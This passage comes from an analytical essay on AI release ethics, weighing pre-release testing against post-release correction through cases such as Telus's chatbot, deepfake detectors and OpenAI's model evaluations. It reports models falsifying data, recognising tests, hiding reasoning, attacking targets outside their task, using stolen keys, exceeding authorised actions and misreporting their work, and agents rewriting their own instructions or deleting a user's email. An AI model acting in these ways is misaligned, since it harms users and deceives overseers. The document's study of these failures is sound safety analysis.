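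It is harder to tell whether the privacy certificate reflects safety work done before or after release. On 21 May 2024, after the roll-out had begun, Telus (2024) announced that the chatbot was the first generative AI tool certified under ISO 31700-1, an international standard for building privacy into a product from the start. The auditing firm KPMG had evaluated the chatbot, but Telus gave no date for the evaluation, so KPMG may well have finished before the roll-out. The certificate covers only privacy, so a certified chatbot can still give customers false information, such as offering a refund that doesn't exist.

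| Safeguard | Timing |
|---|---|
| Staff use the bot internally | Before launch |
| Staff from many departments attack it, and developers repair it | Before launch |
| Testers report the remaining risks | Before launch, by the general practice Telus described in 2025 |
| KPMG checks the tool against the privacy standard | Unclear; Telus announced the certificate after roll-out began |
| People monitor the running tool | After launch |
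| Customers report incidents | After launch |
| Staff refine the guardrails | After launch |

### What the Telus case proves

The case gives some support to Brusseau's argument about safety, because a regulator would have been wrong to consider the job finished at launch. Snively told OneTrust that the faults her colleagues identified were only the ones they found at that time, and that monitoring the tool afterwards has become an important part of how Telus measures risk.

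It gives much less support to his argument about who bears the burden of proof. The developers' position in 2023 was very close to the default of develop and deploy. They held that they had made something good and that anyone who wanted to delay it should say what was wrong with it. Snively couldn't yet do that, but she persuaded both sides to run the test because nobody had enough information, and the test produced the evidence. If Telus had put the burden of proof on the objectors, they would have needed to know about the faults before the test that revealed them.

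Brusseau reasonably concedes that real-world ambiguities blur "the purity of theoretical positions". But the Telus case mostly fits the model of approval before release, with monitoring afterward. Telus tested the product thoroughly, held it back while making repairs, and kept watching it after release.

The case also suggests that testing first doesn't have to stifle a product, which weakens Brusseau's 2022 complaint that conventional ethics defeats itself because hesitation leaves less and less innovation to be hesitant about. The host of the OneTrust podcast says that finding and fixing the faults took far less time than Snively had expected, and Snively says that nobody has questioned the method since.

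But the case is weak evidence that the repairs worked. Telus has not said how many faults its staff found or how bad they were. Its one published result is that the tool helped 28% more customers find what they were looking for than searching the website did. That figure measures usefulness, and might well include customers who were satisfied with a wrong answer.

Canadian Digital Service (2025) had experts check a similar tool's answers to 800 trial questions about Canadian government services, and reported that 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones were accurate. If Telus's chatbot had been as accurate, about 2,500 of its first 50,000 answers would have been wrong, but nobody outside the company can say whether the real number was higher or lower.

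The lack of reported disasters is also weak evidence. Telus says it may publicise a serious incident where the law requires it, or where the law allows it and the public interest favours it, so some serious incidents could go unreported. Nobody ran the chatbot without the second agent, or with the staff tests alone, so we can't tell how much the second agent contributed to the result.

The stakes were also modest, since bad advice about a modem wastes a customer's evening. Snively says that the risks of AI are very different in health care, where Telus also does business. It would take much more evidence than a well-managed phone-support chatbot to show that a firm can manage a system that reads medical scans.

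### AI as the tester

A later Telus project is better evidence for the idea of an AI attacker. The company's 2025 annual report comes with an assistant that answers investors' questions but must never recommend a share or predict a price. Telus Digital's *How TELUS secured its public AI financial agent with confidence before launch* describes how data scientist Matheus Nunes and his colleagues tested it. They wrote roughly 100 difficult questions by hand, covering every failure they could think of. Then they ran Fortify, which made thousands of attacks in 15 categories.

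Fortify found faults that the handwritten questions had missed. The assistant sometimes gave investment advice that it should have refused. It could also be led to answer without citing its sources, and some of what it then said was made up. The team replaced its blocklist of known bad questions with a filter that recognises forbidden subjects however a question is worded. After three rounds of attack and repair, Fortify found no critical faults, and human reviewers judged the remaining ones harmless.

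A Canadian health authority gave a similar account of Fortify to Telus Digital. Its chatbot advises people on careers in health care, and the authority wanted to be sure the bot would never give medical advice. The authority said testing by hand had been slow, with error rates as high as 13%. Telus Digital says the authority's testing time fell by 97%.

Both accounts come from the company that sells Fortify, and neither covers what happened after the public gained access. Still, the basic claim is easy to believe, because a program can try far more questions than a person has the patience to write.

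The timing is awkward for acceleration ethics, because both organisations ran the AI attacker before launch and waited for its results. Further innovation did help with the risks of innovation, by making pre-release testing cheaper and more thorough. So a person who accepts that further innovation repairs the harms of innovation has no particular reason to be impatient with testing, and might even want more of it now that it costs less.

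The same technology is also useful after release. Nunes found that the guardrails behaved differently when he tried another language model, so changing the model can bring back a fault the team thought it had fixed. He plans to have Fortify run automatically on every update. Telus Digital's *Promoting responsible AI with three innovative offerings* describes another of the company's offerings, in which a second language model supervises a chatbot's answers. These are uses of AI for the continuing work that Brusseau's safety argument calls for.

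### The prize for a deepfake detector

The two remedies that Brusseau praised in 2022 addressed a harder problem, because the developer could no longer change the model that people were misusing. One was Stability AI's $200,000 prize for a deepfake detector.

There seems to be no public record of a winner. Someone may have won, but a detector that had solved the problem would surely be better known. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies against their safety promises, records no relevant evidence that Stability AI explicitly advances safety research, though it credits the company with helping outside researchers by publishing its weights and with joining partnerships against child abuse imagery. An offer of money might lead to a repair, but Brusseau counted this one as a response to the harm when it was only an announcement.

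Other organisations have completed such contests, and their results show what a prize can achieve. Facebook's attracted 2,114 participants, who submitted more than 35,000 models, according to Meta AI. The winner received $500,000 and had to make his program public. It was right about 65% of the time, Fortune (2020) reported. Facebook's chief technology officer argued that even an imperfect detector would discourage less skilled forgers and reduce the load on human reviewers. That is reasonable, but the program was far from containing the problem.

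A contest in Singapore had a better outcome. Mezha.Media reports that Wang Weimin, a researcher at the technology company ByteDance, beat 469 teams with a model that was 98.53% accurate. The two contests used different videos, so comparing their winning scores doesn't measure progress. Wang won $100,000, plus a $300,000 grant to turn the model into a product, and planned to build it into a ByteDance platform that sells services to other companies. The grant is of interest because it paid for putting the detector to use.

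Recent contest scores are also high. Machine Heart's *Ant AI Wins CVPR 2026 Challenge* reports that a team from the Chinese company Ant Group beat more than 500 others at detecting AI-generated images. The team scored a ROC AUC of 0.9723 on the contest's robustness test. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector, given one fake and one genuine image at random, rates the fake as more suspicious. Random guessing would score 0.5.

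Detectors do worse outside contests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. The detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. A runner-up in another detector contest, quoted in EPFL's *Deepfake generation and detection is like an arms race*, said that each new way of making fakes requires new work on detection.

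Even a detector with an excellent test score can be wrong about most of what it flags in everyday use, because most pictures and videos are genuine. If people upload a million videos to a site in a day, 1,000 of them fake, and the site's detector matches the 98.53% accuracy of Wang's in the contest for both fake and genuine videos, it will catch about 985 fakes. It will also flag about 14,700 genuine videos. Only about one in sixteen flagged videos will be fake, so somebody will have to review them all or the site will take down many genuine videos.

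More fundamentally, detection is the wrong remedy for deepfake pornography, the harm Brusseau was discussing. A detector helps when the damage depends on people being fooled, as with a forged speech by a politician. A woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her is hardly better off when a program confirms that it is fake, since most of them already knew. A site could use the detector to block the picture, which would help, but people could still share it by private message.

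### PhotoGuard

PhotoGuard, the other remedy, is at least meant to stop a fake before anyone makes it. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), by Salman and colleagues at MIT, describes a program that the owner of a photograph can use to change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. When someone later asks an image generator to alter the photograph, the changes disrupt the generator and the result looks unrealistic. The team showed that this worked against the model they had designed it for.

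This kind of protection has done badly in later tests. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2025) examined three tools that try to stop image generators from copying an artist's style, and found that people could get round all three with little effort. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang et al., 2025) tested several methods meant to prevent editing. The generator usually still produced a good picture that matched the request, and the protection sometimes seemed to improve the match.

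Despite both results, a protection that stops a lazy abuser is worth something, but the person protecting a photograph is at a disadvantage. She has to choose her protection on the day she posts it and can't update other people's copies, while anyone who wants to alter the picture can wait for a better generator. A photograph protected in 2022 must withstand the software of 2026, and so far no one has shown how to achieve this by changing pixels alone.

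PhotoGuard also protects only the pictures that someone has used it on. Teenagers at a school are unlikely to have heard of it, and they don't control the pictures their friends take.

Salman and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that, for PhotoGuard to be fully effective, the companies that develop image generators would have to provide and support the protection instead of leaving it to individual users, which they called a policy component. Brusseau had contrasted cautious safety officers with "motley graduate students whose minds are unpolluted by accepted wisdom", but the researchers he admired made a fairly conventional recommendation, that the makers of a risky product should take responsibility for the safeguard.

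### Software that AI can repair

The best evidence for Brusseau's premise comes from software development, a field he hardly discusses. Programmers have always released software with faults and corrected them later, and AI has greatly sped up this process.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Two months later Google DeepMind announced that its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing each one.

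Those systems find some of the flaws in a program and may miss others. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws with a mathematical proof. Somebody writes down exactly what a program must never do, then proves that it can't do it, in a form that a computer can check line by line. The work used to be so slow that few people attempted it. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

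On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In some cases Claude found bugs that it had to patch before it could prove anything. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, when run as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

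This is a clear example of innovation repairing the harms of innovation. A single project used a new technology to apply a method that had been too expensive for most software to more than a hundred libraries. Anyone can run the checker instead of relying on Anthropic's word.

The proofs cover only the properties that somebody specified, under the stated conditions, so a library that can't crash may still leak a password through a fault that nobody specified. A proof also needs an exact specification. People can define a memory error exactly, but a humiliating picture or a misleading answer about a phone contract would be very hard to define that precisely. Success with software libraries is therefore only weak evidence that engineers can repair the harms of image generators.

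### When a repair works

A repair is most likely to succeed when defence takes fewer resources or less time than causing the harm. Once somebody has proved that a software library has no memory errors, the defender doesn't have to respond to each new input an attacker tries within the proof's limits. Deepfakes give the attacker the advantage, since one improvement in generating them can force the makers of every detector to revise their work. AI can change which side has the advantage, but it also helps attackers, who can use the same program as defenders to find flaws and then exploit them.

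Somebody also has to be paid for the work, or at least have time to do it. Telus had an obvious reason to pay for repairs, because a rude chatbot would have embarrassed it. The people in fake photographs are not Stability AI's customers, so the company loses much less when they are harmed. A prize doesn't fully make up for that, because it pays once for an invention, while a detector needs updating for as long as people keep improving the fakes.

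The open-source program curl, which moves data across the internet for billions of devices, shows how much repair work can depend on a few people. In autumn 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, praised AI-assisted tools that had led his project to fix dozens of bugs. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying rewards for reports of security flaws, because people were sending in so many worthless reports written with AI. AI had made it easy to report a flaw, real or imaginary, but a small group of maintainers, many of them unpaid, still had to spend their time reading the reports.

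The repair must then reach the people at risk. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, published a patch for a serious flaw in March 2017. The credit-reporting company Equifax hadn't installed it when intruders got in that May and took data on about 147 million people. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can avoid this problem because all its users get the new version at once. A developer that releases open weights can publish a safer model but can't control the older one. After Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data, critics pointed out to VentureBeat that other people could train the model on such images again.

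Finally, a repair can cause new harms. Brusseau suggests that machine unlearning, in which engineers make a model forget a person's data, will help with the privacy risks of medical AI. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, a paper he cites in his footnote on this point, found that unlearning can reveal whose data was removed to someone able to compare the model before and after. A person who asked a hospital to remove her data from its model might therefore reveal that she had been a patient. Engineers have proposed ways to limit this leak, so Brusseau can say that innovation is also addressing the problem created by the earlier fix. That may turn out well, but the patient bears the risk in the meantime.

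The premise about repair can still hold, but only under certain conditions, several of which a developer can check before release. It will usually know whether it can still change the system after release, who would pay for repairs, and whether the people most likely to be hurt are its own users or other people. It is harder to predict whether the defence will stay cheaper than the harm. If a developer has no good answers to these questions, "innovation will fix it" is only a hope, and it seems a poor reason to make an objector prove that the release will do harm.

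## What testing before release can and cannot show

A developer has to decide that a system is fit for release before it can repair that system in service, and the large AI companies base this decision mostly on tests. Tests are good at revealing frequent faults, and in September 2026 they led OpenAI to cancel a model it had planned to release in October. They are much worse at ruling out rare faults, and their results have become harder to interpret because the newest models often detect that they are being tested.

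### From test results to a decision

OpenAI, for example, tests its GPT-6 models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. The framework sets thresholds, High and Critical, for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model that crosses one of these thresholds needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it on 3 September, having judged that it had the necessary safeguards, which included automatic monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools.

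OpenAI also measures how a model tends to behave when it has the chance to do something it shouldn't. It gave models ambiguous instructions in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, then counted unauthorised results such as unwanted purchases and leaked data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company made these tasks harder than everyday ones, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing the two models and don't estimate how often customers would see such results.

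Red-teamers then attack the model. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

Outside evaluators can find problems that the company has missed. On 26 October OpenAI gave early access to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request, and released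 the model on 17 November. The filters had blocked all the requests throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if someone got round them or had permission to work without them. It is still a good example of what testing before release can do, because the repair took little effort and no user had come to depend on the faulty version.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides whether to release the model, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside groups such as SecureBio supply evidence but don't take part in the decision.

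### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a model has some fault that appears with probability *p* in each conversation, and a tester runs *n* conversations that are independent of one another. The chance that the tester sees no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

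*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests.

For a service that handles a billion conversations a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
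|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The third column gives an upper limit, so the true number may be zero. But 10,000 clean tests can't show the tester whether the number is zero or 300,000 a day, and better questions wouldn't change that. Whether 300,000 failures would be tolerable depends on the kind of failure. Most people would tolerate that many badly written recipes, but not that many sets of instructions for making a nerve agent.

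Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs with Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 versions in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the rate in that task with that warning could still be as high as 0.015%.

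The same arithmetic makes testing very effective at finding common faults. A tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability *p*, so about 60 tests are enough for a fault that occurs in one conversation in 20. Ability tests are easier still, because one success shows that a model can do something.

Developers knowingly release models that will sometimes fail. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its policy on harassment, before counting its other safeguards. That would leave about 466 violations per million outputs. Testing can never show that a widely used model will have no failures, so any standard for releasing one has to rest on a judgment about how many are acceptable.

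### The driverless-car comparison

Driverless cars raised the same problem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show they were no deadlier than human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would lengthen the trial. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show whether the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

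Waymo has since collected much of the evidence by carrying passengers. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company's comparison with human drivers in the same cities found about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Serious injuries are common enough to make this comparison informative, but deaths were still too rare to compare separately. At the human rate, only about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would have proved little. A simple count of deaths would also include crashes that a Waymo did nothing to cause, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

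The Waymo evidence helps Brusseau's side, because most of it could only have come from service. But Waymo used staged release rather than releasing first and correcting later. It spent years with safety drivers in the cars, then opened its service one area at a time, and its total mileage grew slowly enough for engineers to study each crash. A chatbot can reach more people in its first week than Waymo has ever carried, so it could do much of its harm before anyone has analysed the evidence.

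AI developers could copy Waymo's method of using a more common harm to learn about a rarer one. For example, they might treat small unauthorised purchases as a warning of large ones. The method is weaker for AI because nobody has shown that a model's minor and major faults have similar causes, as serious injuries and deaths on the road usually do.

### Getting more from a small test

Two methods try to predict rare failures without running billions of tests.

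Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the first in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each question in a sample, they estimate the probability that it will draw out the bad behaviour, which can be far too small to detect by counting failures. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it. They then look only at the questions with the highest probabilities. As the sample grows, the highest probability rises along a fairly regular curve, which they extend to larger samples.

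Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10⁹ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 4 at 10,000 questions and about 2.7 at 100,000. The worst of those 100,000 questions would produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries. A tester who has seen no failures would therefore have good reason to expect some.

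Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger samples, in some cases a thousand times the size of the original. For dangerous requests, 86% of their risk forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to judge whether to expect a handful of failures or a million, but not to determine whether a model was just above or just below a limit. The method also works only for behaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

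OpenAI uses a second method based on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an older model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way to see how accurate their predictions had been.

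When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right, about as many as guessing would. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones developers most want to know about.

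The method's worst forecast was for a habit, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, of using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, particularly in how tools behave, and think engineers can reduce them. They also found that their method would have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1 came out, though nobody had thought to test for it.

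The forecast for each model depends on what people did with the one before, which is awkward for anyone who wants all the safety work done before release. The first product of its kind has no such record. Williams and colleagues got useful, though weaker, forecasts from a public collection of chats, so an outside evaluator can do some of this forecasting without the company's data. But those chats exist only because somebody had already released a chatbot. The forecasts support OpenAI's iterative deployment, and they also strengthen the pre-release gate, because they give the person deciding whether to release a model something better than a guess. In June 2026 OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had begun using the method alongside its other checks.

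### When the test differs from use

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those in the test. In April 2025, for instance, an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests and then flattered its users so heavily that the company withdrew it.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the setting matters. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking puzzles and planted a second copy of the answer somewhere the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the planted copy in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement presented the test as a sign of progress and gave figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

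The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also set Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked targets outside the challenge. In some of those runs, it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects or invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

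Both tests checked whether a model would go beyond what it had permission to do, and they produced failure rates of 0%, 12% and 0.4%. None of these is the rate in actual use, which depends on how often customers give the model each kind of job and how carefully they word their requests. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its system card to note that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had also published AISI's finding in the card, apparently at release, so readers could compare the two tests.

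### Models that notice the test

Testing before release is less informative if a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs that a model has recognised a test. Apollo found references to being in a test in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra would behave well.

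Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, then 10,000 clean tests count as only 5,000, and the highest plausible failure rate doubles to 0.06%. This assumes the model always writes down when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so the true share of tests recognised could well be higher.

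Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's challenge was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out the targets were fake, the 12% overstates the danger. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra, and notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

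Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It found 34 serious faults with Astra, or 0.063%, and 73 with Sol. In one, the user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, which is far less than in Apollo's tests but far more than the 0.76% in the employees' original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious faults than Sol, so the improvement over Sol seems real, even if the exact rates aren't reliable.

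### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same day that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

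Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and concealed what it had or hadn't done.

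This is strong evidence that a gate can work. The faults were common enough for tests to measure, and the company gave up a product it expected to be a major improvement. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report of what an agent did is unlikely to notice that the agent exceeded its instructions. Continuing safety relies on people noticing such things, so correction after release would have worked poorly here.

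The case is also relevant to who should have the burden of proof. As at Telus, the evidence against the release existed only because the company had tested first, and only its own staff had it.

Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked how the company had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the cancellation great news but said that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask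 whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He has found in his research that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would not predict.

The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new model for its customers' hardest projects. (OpenAI had also published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 26 October 2026 for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, but sharing a number with the cancelled model doesn't show that Terra came from it.) Customers therefore waited perhaps a month or so longer than planned for a better Astra, which is a small loss if the cancelled model was as bad as Jain's account suggests.

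It is less clear that the replacement met a higher standard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's summary of its own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but when reporting on its work, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omissions in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

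OpenAI cancelled one model partly because its reports were less honest than its predecessor's. Seven weeks later it released another whose reports were also less honest than that predecessor's in one respect. The difference between the two cases may have been one of degree, and leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But OpenAI has not published a limit, so nobody outside the company can check whether this explains the different decisions. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the work to become harder as models improve.

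### Systems that keep changing after release

Everything so far assumes that people use the same system that was tested. But some systems change themselves as they run, by storing memories, writing themselves new instructions or acquiring new skills. In *Position*, which first appeared in 2025, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety must come before deployment for the extreme case, open-ended AI. An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer would find both new and learnable.

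They define both words by how well an observer can predict the system. A system is *novel* if an observer who stops learning at some moment will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than earlier ones. It is *learnable* if an observer who has watched for longer predicts later outputs better. A tester who approves the system at release is the observer who stops learning. Even if everything the tester saw was within the acceptable level of risk, something the system does a month later may exceed it.

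Fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but Sheth and colleagues give examples from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. One user had told the agent to ask before acting. As its working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

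If nobody can foresee how a system will behave after release, a test before release can't establish that it is safe, however long the developer waits. Yet the argument for putting safety first is that developers shouldn't release such systems. Sheth and colleagues accept that one-time testing cannot assess these systems and write that continuous evaluation is essential, which is very close to Brusseau's argument about safety. Under their definition, continued observation should help, because an observer who keeps learning will predict a learnable system better than one who stopped at release.

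Unpredictability therefore supports safety work after release at least as well as it supports a safety check before it. The case for holding a system back also requires that its failures could be severe or irreversible, and that the people monitoring it might learn too slowly to prevent them. Sheth and colleagues make both claims, and they accept much looser limits for art and games than for science or robotics. Acceleration ethics has no good answer to this combination, because learning from a disaster comes too late to prevent it.

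A gate can usefully test the controls on such a system. Before release, a developer can check whether a safety instruction survives when the agent's memory fills up, whether someone gets an alert when the agent rewrites its own instructions, and whether the user can stop the agent from another device. The OpenClaw user whose email was disappearing needed only the last of these, and a tester could have found it missing without predicting what the agent would do.

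## How correction after release works, and how fast it must be

Because tests can't rule out rare faults, the developer of any widely used system ends up correcting some of them after release. This takes seven steps: recording how people use the system, detecting a fault, judging how serious it is, restricting the system or rolling it back, repairing the fault, testing the repair and reporting what happened. OpenAI completed most of these steps in about a week in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The following winter Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced millions of sexualised pictures of real people, and reporters could still get such pictures from it after two rounds of restrictions.

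### The seven steps

A chatbot might occasionally tell a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine.

To find this out, the developer needs a record of conversations. It has to keep them long enough to search, and it has to let a person or another AI model read them. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, so a company that respects their privacy may delete conversations early or promise business customers not to read theirs. Every such promise makes some faults harder to find. (With open weights the developer has no record at all, since the conversations take place on other people's computers.)

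Someone then has to look for the right kind of error. Most parents can't tell that a dose is wrong, and one whose child falls ill will call a doctor, not the company. If the fault affects 5,000 conversations a day and one parent in 1,000 reports it, the company gets five reports a day, mixed in with thousands of complaints about slow replies and lost passwords. The company could read a random sample of messages instead, but if the fault occurs once in 100,000 messages, reviewers must read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An AI model can read that many, provided someone has told it to check doses.

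Next, the company has to decide whether five reports came from five users who misread an answer or point to a fault that has produced thousands of dangerous answers. If it ranks faults by the number of complaints, it will fix annoying ones before dangerous ones. Harm that builds slowly is especially easy to misjudge, because each message may look harmless. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely man every night for two months may harm him more than one rude reply would, but a reviewer who reads the messages one at a time will approve them all.

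The company can restrict the system before anyone knows the cause of the fault. It might make the chatbot refuse all questions about doses, though this would also turn away a nurse with a good reason to ask. Or it can roll back to an earlier version, if it has one without the fault and is willing to lose the new version's improvements. Commercial reluctance matters most here, because customers usually prefer the new version.

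The repair takes longer because engineers have to work out why the fault occurs. They then need to rerun the old tests, add one for the fault those tests missed, and try to trigger the fault in other ways. A team in a hurry may test only the exact wording users reported.

Finally, the company has to tell people about the error. A rollback prevents new wrong answers, but a parent who has already written down the wrong dose will keep using it until someone tells them it's wrong. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, which is partly why some laws now require developers to report serious incidents.

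### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula gives the cost of being slow:

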